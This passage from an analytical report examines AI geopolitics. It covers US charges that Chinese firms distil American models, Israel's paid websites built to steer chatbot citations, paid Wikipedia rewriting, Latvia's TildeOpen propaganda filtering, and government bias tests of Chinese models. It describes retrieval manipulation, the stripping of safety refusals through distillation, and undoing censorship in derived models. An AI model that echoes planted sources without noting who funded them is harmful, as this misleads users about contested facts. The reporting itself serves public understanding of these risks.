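Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had made a broader accusation on April 23, 2026. In memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments, he wrote that foreign entities, principally in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. He named no companies and accepted that legitimate distillation is an essential part of AI development.

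Kratsios gave two main reasons for concern. The first is that distillers can sell models that seem to match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. The second, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, is that distillers can strip out security protections and "undo mechanisms that ensure those AI models are ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

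The memorandum tells departments to share information with American AI companies about distillation campaigns, help the companies coordinate, work with them on best practices, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Kratsios announced no sanctions, and Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten any Chinese laboratory.

Congress had started on something stronger. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on April 15. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, summarises its main steps:

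1. The secretary of state assesses which "foreign entities of concern" are extracting the capabilities of closed American models.
2. The government publishes their names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".
3. Those named become eligible for the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts exports to foreign organisations, and for blocking sanctions, which freeze their assets.

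The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 on April 22, according to The Lobby's tracking page for the bill, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill seems to have stalled there, and there is no sign that the full House has voted on it. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. H.R. 8283 is not among the three that Eastland names in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

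The administration has also been slow to punish anyone. After the September advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List "will be on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft. Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese company for distillation. Z.AI has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military.

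One obstacle is the lack of an agreed definition of an attack. Two representatives introduced a bill on October 22 that would have the standards agency NIST develop one with industry, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Chinese developers face similar uncertainty. One person told Reuters that they had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

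Diplomacy may also have discouraged Washington from sanctioning China's leading AI companies. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had several meetings planned for 2026, and sanctions could have wrecked them. Just Security, which argues that Washington should escalate in stages, warns that Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

### China's replies

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. In September, the Commerce Ministry called the new claims groundless and said distillation is "a common practice" among AI companies, including American ones. It accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry" and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

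China's position was less absolute in private. American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (May 2026) makes the fullest Chinese argument. It accuses the United States of a double standard, citing Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built using data from OpenAI's GPT models. It also cites the coding tool Cursor, whose American maker promoted its Composer 2 model before admitting that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

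These examples show that the technique is ordinary, but they don't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 as an open-weight model for others to build on. The Cursor case is embarrassing mainly because the company had not mentioned that it started from Kimi K2.5.

Fudan's explanation of American motives is more persuasive. Training a frontier model can cost billions of dollars, and that spending becomes a burden rather than an advantage when a competitor gets similar capabilities cheaply. On this account, American companies want the government to protect their investment, so they describe a commercial problem as a security threat.

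A more uncomfortable objection concerns the companies' own training data. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading books from pirate libraries. A California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use but let the claims over pirated copies go ahead. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works (Fortune, 2026). When Anthropic made its accusation, Elon Musk, whose company competes with it, joked that the Chinese had stolen what Anthropic stole from human coders.

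Just Security replies that American courts can hold an AI company responsible if it infringes copyright, and that the government's interest in keeping advanced AI out of Chinese weapons does not depend on whether American developers behaved well. Both points are fair, but the second is a large concession. If the case for sanctions is about military power, accusing Chinese developers of theft adds little to it, and American companies are poorly placed to make that accusation.

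### How much capability distillation transfers

American officials' descriptions of the effect of distillation are hard to reconcile. Kratsios wrote in April that unauthorised copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The September advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". On the day of the advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us".

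These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a company could rely heavily on distillation and still get only a partial copy. But the agencies inferred the method's importance largely from the size of the campaigns. The number of queries is a poor measure of what a company gained, because it may throw away most of the answers or find that they barely improve its model.

IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think tank memo that favours government action, acknowledges this uncertainty. It says a teacher model's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned, and don't always help. It also says distillation may do little for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. But Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for this kind of training, which weakens the second point.

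Fudan's critique lists DeepSeek's designs for processing long texts at lower cost, which DeepSeek could not have learned from Claude's answers, however many it collected. The critique also cites the popularity of Chinese open-weight models, including the 113,000 models that developers have derived from Alibaba's Qwen. This is weaker evidence of independent innovation, because a partly distilled model can also be popular.

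The US official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

Some of the best evidence comes from what happened when distillation became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but had not finished it. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, so Z.AI probably depended on American models' outputs to some extent. Yet the same week it released GLM-5.4, built on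 an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's size, and claimed that a new design let it match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, Z.AI can still make progress without the outputs it had hoped to use.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, but the sources give no comparable estimate for losing access to American outputs. A US rule restricting that computing power took effect on November 19, after Anthropic announced new safeguards against distillation in October. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

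This evidence suggests that distillation saves Chinese developers time and money, especially on skills that a model can demonstrate in examples, such as coding. It does not show that they would have nothing without it. The savings probably differ from company to company, and only the companies could measure them, by training the same model with and without the American outputs.

Anthropic says illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. That is plausible, because the distiller chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. But distillation doesn't automatically remove restrictions. At least one of DeepSeek's distilled models kept some of the censorship in R1, so a developer who wanted to keep Claude's refusals could presumably do so.

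By the same reasoning, a model that a Chinese company trains on Claude's answers may pick up some of Claude's political assumptions along with its coding skills. The experiments on hidden preferences suggest that this risk is limited, because the effect was most consistent when teacher and student descended from the same model. A Chinese developer that must satisfy its government's censors would still have a reason to filter the answers first, or to ask for versions that a censor would accept.

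### Power and profit

American officials openly link the dispute to national power. Kratsios's office tied the memorandum to a White House plan that refers to "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment", according to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models*. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* quotes Huizenga as saying that China must not obtain the "transformative cyber capabilities" of American models. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines chip controls meant to preserve America's lead, and that authoritarian governments could use the copied capabilities militarily.

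Chinese officials also talk about power, but they present China as a country that others are trying to hold back. The embassy called the September accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

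The strategic explanation predicts this behaviour, in which one state denies a rival the outputs of its models and the rival's companies seek technical skills. Kratsios's remark about ideological neutrality shows some concern with content, but he worried that distillers would remove an American influence.

Commercial motives could explain much of the same behaviour. IAPS cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. Both would object to a cheap imitation from any country, particularly now that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is gaining users in the United States. The Chinese companies save money by training on Claude's answers, whatever the effect on China's place in the world.

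Huizenga's bill, H.R. 8283, covers foreign entities of concern, and the draft that Bloomberg saw was aimed at China and Russia. A law meant to protect property would apply to anyone who copied a model without permission, including another American company. The companies may mainly want to protect their revenue, but Congress is considering a measure against rival states.

China's conduct fits the prediction less well. Its companies give away the weights of leading models, including DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro, and Beijing allows this even though American developers can train on those models as easily as anyone. Beijing may think it gains more from foreigners' use of Chinese models than it loses by sharing them. It may also have less to protect while its companies are behind.

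## Governments that hire firms to shape chatbot answers

Israel pays American firms to publish websites for chatbots to find, and the contracts are public because of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 US law. FARA requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, file their contracts, and label the material they distribute. By contrast, researchers know about the Russian campaigns from leaks.

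### The contract with Clock Tower X

Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for over two years, runs Clock Tower X. The firm works for Israel's foreign ministry through Havas, a French advertising group. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, first reported the contract in September 2025. The institute is a Washington think tank that advocates a less interventionist American foreign policy.

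Most of the contract covers ordinary social media work. According to *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025), the firm promised 100 original pieces a month and 5,000 variants of them, with 80% of the material tailored to Generation Z. It also promised 50 million paid views a month.

A clause on AI commits Clock Tower to "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the family of models behind ChatGPT, so the clause seems to mean that chatbots should describe Israel in the client's preferred terms.

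By March 2026 the firm had at least 11 sites, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. Each has a different apparent purpose. Fact Signal checks facts, Justorium covers law, and Truth About Iran criticises Iran. An Allyvia article that Clock Tower X (2026) filed with the Justice Department argues for an American-owned nuclear facility in Israel.

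### From $6 million to $46.5 million

| Filing | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6 million | To the end of 2025 |
| December 2025 | $9 million, of which $3 million for advertising | Probably January to March 2026 |
| June 2026 | $31.5 million (seven payments of $4.5 million) | April to October 2026 |

These add up to the $46.5 million that news outlets reported in July 2026. Some reports instead describe the December filing as raising the original contract from $6 million to $9 million, which would reduce the total to $40.5 million. But The Intercept's *Trump pal funneled millions of Israeli gov’t cash into US media* cites a later filing showing that Clock Tower had received over $15 million, which fits separate sums of $6 million and $9 million. The higher total is therefore probably right, although in July it still included payments for future months.

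The filings do not give a separate amount for AI. In the June document, Clock Tower X (2026) labels all seven payments "Digital Advertising". The best indication is The Intercept's account of where the earlier money went. About $6 million went to SparkFire, a company whose AI holds text-message conversations with Americans, and just under $5 million went to Portman Road Strategies for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. About $500,000 more went to a subsidiary of Salem Media, the conservative broadcaster where Parscale is an executive, for advertising.

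SparkFire and the Salem advertising alone accounted for over 40% of the $15 million. Portman Road's owner also runs another firm whose staff helped build the websites, so some of Portman Road's share may have paid for them. Even so, the websites probably cost far less than $46.5 million, and accounts that present the whole sum as the price of influencing chatbots are misleading.

SparkFire evidently wants some people, not only machines, to read the sites, because its text messages often link to them. Even so, most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month.

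### A service that companies also buy

Marketers call this work generative engine optimisation. It aims to get chatbots to retrieve and cite a client's pages, and it extends the long-established business of search engine optimisation, which aims to get those pages to the top of Google's results.

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Market Brew, a company that Parscale's firm invests in, built an imitation AI platform and ran searches on it to see which pages it picked. The platform favoured pages with solid sources, a factual tone and tight organisation. Clock Tower X's *Promised Reform, Old Practice* (2026), an article on the site Paxpoint about Palestinian Authority payments to prisoners, fits this pattern, with short numbered points that a chatbot could easily copy.

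A second contractor, Piro, sells companies a service it calls "AI Story Optimization". For Israel it runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a supposed think tank that published more than 100 articles in under a month in summer 2026. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that a detection tool classified three of the articles as entirely AI-written apart from their bibliographies. The headlines are questions a user might type, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?", and the site includes a file that helps language models read it. Havas sent Piro invoices for $900,000 and $100,000.

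There is some evidence that such techniques work. NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026), an explainer openly hostile to Israel, cites a research paper that tested them on about 10,000 queries. The paper found that adding citations, statistics and quotations made a source up to 40% more visible in AI-generated answers. The company that runs Hanover's website says that about 70 articles raised the share of questions for which chatbots cited a cybersecurity client from 14% to 75%, but it made those measurements itself and published them to attract customers.

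A hospital or a human rights group could use all of these techniques to get accurate pages into chatbots' answers, so the techniques are not dishonest in themselves. But they make footnotes and a calm tone less reliable as signs of a trustworthy page, and both readers and search systems use those signs.

### Do chatbots cite the sites?

Journalists have run several small tests of whether chatbots cite Clock Tower's sites. The Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, tried to get three chatbots to cite them and failed. Axios, a mainstream news outlet, searched ChatGPT using wording from one of the sites and got no citations either. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its material, but the team would not share any data.

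The first positive results came in July 2026 from Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, by Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute. He asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States. It answered "Yes", with Allyvia as its top source. In August, Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing the Hanover Institute, according to Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza*. *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (Midlane, 2026), published by the left-wing British outlet Novara Media, credits those tests to Piro, which seems to be a mistake. Novara could not reproduce the result.

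| Tester | Sites | Cited by | Not cited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | Clock Tower | None | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude |
| Axios | Clock Tower | None | ChatGPT |
| Drop Site | Clock Tower | Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini | Not reported |
| Politico | Hanover | ChatGPT, Perplexity | Not reported |
| Novara Media | Hanover | None | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity |
| Jerusalem Post | Hanover | Perplexity | Not reported |

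Chatbots sometimes cite these sites, and Perplexity is the one most often found citing them. Nobody has published a rate over a large set of questions. The same chatbot can retrieve different pages from one day to the next, which may be the only reason Politico and Novara got different results. No tester repeated a question with the sites blocked, so the answers might have been just as favourable to Israel without them.

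### Retrieval reported as training

The citations that testers observed show that chatbots retrieved material, not that they trained on it. Scott Stouffer, who founded Market Brew, told Axios that it is a misconception that anyone can persuade AI systems directly. He said he aims to make systems "more likely to retrieve" the client's information when someone asks a question. Drop Site's headline, however, says that Israel is paying to "train" chatbots. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) had also interpreted the contract as a plan to create data for models to train on, and Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* suggested something similar.

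OpenAI uses one crawler for ChatGPT's search and another for pages that may go into training, and site owners can allow either one without the other.

Some of the material could still end up in training data. Drop Site found 912 captures of Clock Tower's sites in Common Crawl between January and June 2026. If all had come from a single monthly crawl, they would have made up about one page in 2.3 million. The archive held more than 40 times as many captures of Pravda's English-language site. Drop Site cites the 250-document study to suggest that so few pages could be enough, but that study did not test opinions.

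Cleveland-Stout also asked questions meant to make the chatbots answer from their training rather than a web search, and saw signs of the network's material in Gemini and Copilot but not in ChatGPT or Claude. This is weak evidence that the chatbots were trained on the material, because an outsider can't be sure that a chatbot did not search, and Israel's supporters make the same arguments elsewhere. The articles also only began to appear in October 2025, which left little time for them to enter training data.

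### What disclosure changes

Every Clock Tower site carries a notice that the material is "distributed by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel". When the Washington Examiner asked Parscale about the sites, he replied, "You didn’t ‘uncover’ anything", because his filings already listed them. He denies running a foreign influence campaign and says he is correcting false claims by Iran.

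He has a good case on openness. The U.S. Department of Justice lists 16 filings of Clock Tower's informational material in July 2026 alone. FARA allows foreign governments to try to persuade Americans, provided their agents register and label the material, so omitting the label can turn lawful advocacy into an offence. The label also matters morally, because readers who know that a government paid for an article can discount it. The Social Design Agency set out to keep its readers from knowing that.

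The weakness of the defence is that the notice sits at the bottom of a page the chatbot's user may never see. To find it, the user would have to ask for sources, follow the link and scroll down. FARA requires the foreign government's agent to disclose, but a company whose chatbot summarises the article has no matching duty.

Drop Site tested whether chatbots pass the notice on by asking five of them for the latest news from Paxpoint. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. The test was easy because the question named the site. A question about food supplies in Gaza does not prompt the chatbot to check who owns its sources. A retrieval system may also give the model only an excerpt that leaves out the footer.

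Labels could be more prominent. Zeteo's *SCOOP* reports that IsraelFact.com, another site that Israel funds, tells visitors "Israel pays for this site". Hanover names its funders on a separate page and says it has stopped calling itself independent, but its articles have no named authors and its site looks like a research institute's. Clock Tower's sites also look independent at first glance, and its text messages go out in the name of supposed peace organisations. The people running a campaign can obey the disclosure law and still rely on most people not noticing who is behind it.

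AI companies could make better use of the notices than readers do. The wording is the same on every Clock Tower page, so a simple text search would find it, and a chatbot could then name Israel whenever it cited one of the sites. No similar search would find Russia's copies of Wikipedia.

### Paid rewriting of Wikipedia

Governments can also pay to change a source that chatbots and readers already rely on. In January 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, published an investigation into a London firm that had Wikipedia pages rewritten for governments and other clients.

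A new website has to build up its search ranking, whereas a Wikipedia article usually appears in search results already. Rewriting a few paragraphs on Wikipedia could therefore affect chatbot answers more than publishing a hundred articles on Allyvia. The changes also spread without further effort, because many sites copy Wikipedia and developers train models on it.

Wikipedia's disclosure rules work badly here even when editors follow them. Paid editors must declare who is paying them, but they can do so on their user page, on the article's discussion page or in the edit history. The article itself doesn't show which sentences a government paid for, so a chatbot that retrieves it has no disclosure to pass on. A dataset that contains only the article's text also lacks the disclosure.

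### What Israel wants from the campaign

Israel's stated aim is to change American public opinion. Clock Tower's filings describe a campaign "to combat anti-Semitism" in the United States, and the contract measures the firm's performance by "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches. *Israel Hires Conservative Data Broker for $500,000 Campaign to Reshape US Opinion* (2026) describes a newer and more explicit contract, an October 2026 agreement that requires the media company Starboard to report a "Cost-Per-Converted-Voice" after 120 days of content and polling. This measure is close to the price per swayed answer in the made-up border dispute.

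Israel raised its public diplomacy budget from $150 million in 2025 to $730 million in 2026 because American opinion of the country had worsened. In a Pew survey, 60% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier. Prime Minister Netanyahu calls social media the most important weapon in this effort.

The campaign fits the mass-medium explanation in nearly every way. It targets chatbots people use now, through the pages they retrieve on subjects in the news. Its sites published hundreds of pages about Iran within weeks of the first American and Israeli strikes. American support matters a great deal to Israel's security, so the motive is strategic in a broad sense. But Israel would have the same reason to court American voters if AI had no effect on the balance of power, and it spends much of the campaign's money on text messages and advertising.

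Israeli officials may have discussed future models in documents that, unlike the public filings, American law does not require them to publish. The contract's AI clause is also worded loosely enough to cover training.

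## How states protect their own models and data

A government worried about foreign influence on AI models can restrict the data that leaves the country, test foreign models and build replacements, or support developers who filter hostile text out of their training data. These measures usually have other purposes too, such as protecting patients' privacy or making chatbots useful in a language with few speakers.

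### Filtering Russian politics out of TildeOpen

Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe an open-weight model that the Latvian company Tilde trained on 2 trillion tokens, mostly text in 34 European languages. As far as the team knows, nobody had filtered training data for Russian state propaganda before. Most of the text came from public web collections, including CulturaX, in which Waight and colleagues found Chinese state phrasing. Tilde cleaned it in four main steps:

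1. Drop sites on public and in-house blocklists, including outlets under EU sanctions, sites that Latvia's media regulator restricts, and the Pravda network.
2. Remove repeated passages and garbled or very short pages, and replace personal details such as phone numbers with invented ones.
3. Sort the remaining Russian-language documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together.
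4. Delete the clusters whose keywords concern geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects.

The last step removed about 5% of the Russian documents. If these were of average length, they contained roughly 4 billion tokens. The remaining 77.5 billion Russian tokens made up about 4% of the training data.

Tilde had to exclude the sanctioned sites because EU law bans the distribution of their content. It also chose to delete whole subjects, which the team justifies by pointing to Russian law. Since March 2022, Russians who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison, and a law of December 2022 suppresses dissent from the state's position on LGBT rights. Russian-language pages on these subjects therefore lean towards the state's view even when no propagandist wrote them. Bergmanis and colleagues say that their text in other languages comes from places where people can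 publish a range of views. The claim is weaker for Turkish, one of the 34 languages, because Turkey ranks near the bottom of the World Press Freedom Index.

*SWARM* (2026) presents 2,183 search results in nine languages, which trained coders labelled by whether they supported Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the documents that did, because mainstream sites also carry such material. Software that examines the content does better, but the best language model scored only 0.73 on a measure where 1 means finding every such document and flagging no others. Smaller models often classified pages that merely discussed a narrative as endorsing it.

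Tilde's topic filter can't detect a document's position either, because clusters of words reveal only its subject. The filter could remove an exiled Russian journalist's report on the killings in Bucha along with the Kremlin's denials. Tilde applied it only to Russian, so slanted text in other languages could stay in. In *The LLM data dilemma*, Bergmanis complains about pro-Russian Serbian sites that use fake photos and that the EU does not ban. Tilde's own blocklists may cover some of these sites.

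Tilde has not measured whether the filter changed the model's answers, because training a second model without it would have cost too much. The team also ran no tests for political bias. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda, and that such strict filtering may have removed ordinary Russian public discussion, for example on forums.

Tilde's filter isn't neutral, and a critic could object that it simply replaced one viewpoint with another. A model that learns about the war from Polish, Ukrainian and English text, and from hardly any Russian text, will probably describe it as those sources do. Bergmanis writes that the developers often had to make "judgment calls" about what was acceptable. But the unfiltered data wasn't neutral either, since Russian censors had already shaped it. Tilde published its method and its reasons, and anyone who disagrees can download the same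 public collections and filter them differently. A Chinese dataset that must meet the official standard of a "correct" viewpoint gives its users less choice.

### What the rules on data exports cover

A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern". It carries out Executive Order 14117, which President Biden signed in 2024. China had already built broader controls through its 2017 Cybersecurity Law, two 2021 laws on data security and personal information, and later regulations.

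| | US Justice Department rule | China's export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Genetic, biometric, health, financial and location data, some personal identifiers, and data related to the government | Personal information, and "important data" whose leak could harm national security or the economy |
| Destinations | China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela | All foreign countries |
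| Size | Varies by type, from genetic data on more than 100 people to health records on more than 10,000; any amount of government-related data | Strictest for important data and for personal information on more than a million people |
| Method | Ban on sales; security conditions on some contracts for services, jobs and investment | Government security assessment for the largest or most sensitive exports, and a standard contract or certification for many others |

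The American rule is mainly a defence against espionage. A foreign intelligence service could use location data to follow soldiers, or medical records to blackmail officials. But the 2024 order also warned that countries of concern could use bulk data to create and refine AI. One of the rule's examples is a chatbot trained on Americans' health records. If the chatbot can reproduce those records, a company that knowingly sells access to it in a country of concern counts as selling access to the data.

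The rule does not cover most other training data. It excludes information already available in widely distributed media, such as a news archive, and data that does not concern individuals, such as a factory's maintenance log, even if that data is a trade secret. Other export laws may protect some technical records.

China's category of important data can include industrial records, which the June 2026 dataset plan encourages Chinese organisations to share with one another. China's controls therefore do more than the American rule to stop the kind of data Späth considers most valuable from leaving the country. The Policy Center for the New South's *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026) argues that the Chinese laws also formalise the Communist Party's control over information. China also blocks foreign websites and has separate rules on what AI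 training data may contain.

Foreign developers can still get ordinary web text despite both sets of export controls. CulturaX, for example, includes Chinese documents. The controls matter much more to a company that wants to train a medical model on scans from hospitals in both countries.

### American tests of Chinese models

American officials also test Chinese models for ideological bias. State and Commerce Department officials asked the models standard lists of questions in Chinese and English, then scored how closely the answers followed the Communist Party's line, according to a memo described in *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

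In September 2025, the US Commerce Department published the results of tests by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

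That ratio makes the difference sound larger than it was. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. A person using DeepSeek in English would therefore have seen about one more such claim in every 30 to 50 answers than someone using an American model.

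In December 2025, CAISI reported a similar difference between languages for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's earlier ones because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions.

A State Department spokesperson said in July 2026 that Chinese AI is "designed to advance Beijing's narratives", according to Engadget's summary of a CNBC report. If the main purpose were to persuade foreigners, the slant should be at least as large in foreign languages as in Chinese. CAISI's scores look more like the result of domestic censorship that partly carries over into other languages.

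Even so, the effect on foreigners can be substantial. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports an experiment by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese official messaging in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in four, sometimes without mentioning the country in the question. The topic triggered the switch regardless of which country the user asked about, so a rule written to protect the party in China can distort an answer about ethnic minorities in Europe.

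CAISI's results are plausible, but the office is not impartial. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The test also covers only Chinese narratives, so an American model could be badly slanted in some other direction and still score well. A broader academic audit, *Do language models favor their home countries?*, found that DeepSeek favours China but also rates some Western leaders highly.

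A company may also be using a modified version of the model that officials graded. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model derived from it answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

CAISI has since assessed stronger Chinese models for other risks. Its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking. Neither report includes scores for political narratives, although Waight's team found V4 Pro unusually favourable to the Chinese government.

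The political tests could still contribute to restrictions. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that parts of the administration have pushed for an effective ban on foreign open models. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to the Entity List. Opponents worry that a ban would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper competitors, which also gives those companies a reason to welcome it.

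### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government also sets political conditions on the models it buys, including American ones. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires answers to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for such judgements or can readily see them.

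The order regulates a model's answers and does not prescribe its training data. A company can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing the model's instructions and test results, without handing over the weights. The order applies only to federal purchases, so a company can still sell a noncompliant model to other customers. NIST separately announced that CAISI will help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement.

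The order itself reflects a political viewpoint, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI and names no conservative equivalent. Developers who want government contracts have a reason to train their models against the ideas it names, and they might supply the same models to other customers. The order is still much weaker than the Chinese requirement, which covers models offered to the public regardless of who buys them. But both governments describe their preferred answers as correct or neutral. The phrase "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking" reappears in NSTM-4, the White House memorandum on distillation, as a quality that American models have and foreign copies might lose.

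### A model for smaller languages

TildeOpen is also a sovereign model, one that a state builds or sponsors to avoid depending on foreign ones. Tilde won 2 million hours of computing time in a European Commission competition, according to LUMI, the supercomputer in Finland on which the model was trained. Tilde's chief executive argues that Europe can't be sovereign in AI while it depends on English-centred models from abroad. Public institutions can also run the model on local servers and keep their data in the EU, according to Research Latvia's *World-Class AI Model for European Languages Developed in Latvia*.

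Good evidence supports the language argument. Tilde asked two professional editors in each language to mark errors in Latvian and Estonian text. In Latvian, TildeOpen made fewer than one error per 100 words, compared with three for EuroLLM, another European model, and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. The test was small, and Gemma 2 did better on questions that required factual knowledge. Still, a Latvian ministry that needs letters in correct Latvian has a reason to want such a model, regardless of its views on propaganda or the balance of power.

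TildeOpen is less independent than the word "sovereign" suggests. Tilde used American AMD chips and based the model's design on Meta's Llama 3. Bergmanis writes that the most readily available training text comes from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, both American organisations.

Nor does adapting a model to a country's language necessarily protect it against hostile propaganda. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested Google's Gemma 3 and three models that other developers had fine-tuned from it. For ten disputed subjects, such as whether Ukraine has a Nazi regime, each model had to divide 100% between the factual account and the Russian one. These are the averages for a detailed, analytical prompt in Russian:

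| Model | Intended users | Share given to the factual account |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | General | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |

Kamińska and Klynina conclude that the Ukrainian-oriented model, Lapa, resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented one, Saiga, most. The finding depends heavily on Lapa. MamayLM, which a Bulgarian institute built to support Ukraine's digital sovereignty, did about as well as Saiga. Scores also varied widely with the format. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma gave the factual account 35% of the time in the analytical format and 75% of the time in a conversational one.

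The proposed explanation is that Saiga may have learned from Russian text in which critics refute the Kremlin's claims, while Lapa may have learned mostly from Ukrainian literature and everyday language. The researchers did not inspect either model's training data, so this is a guess. If it is right, Tilde may have made its model more susceptible to false claims in Russian by filtering out the refutations along with the propaganda.

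### Whether divided data makes hostile models

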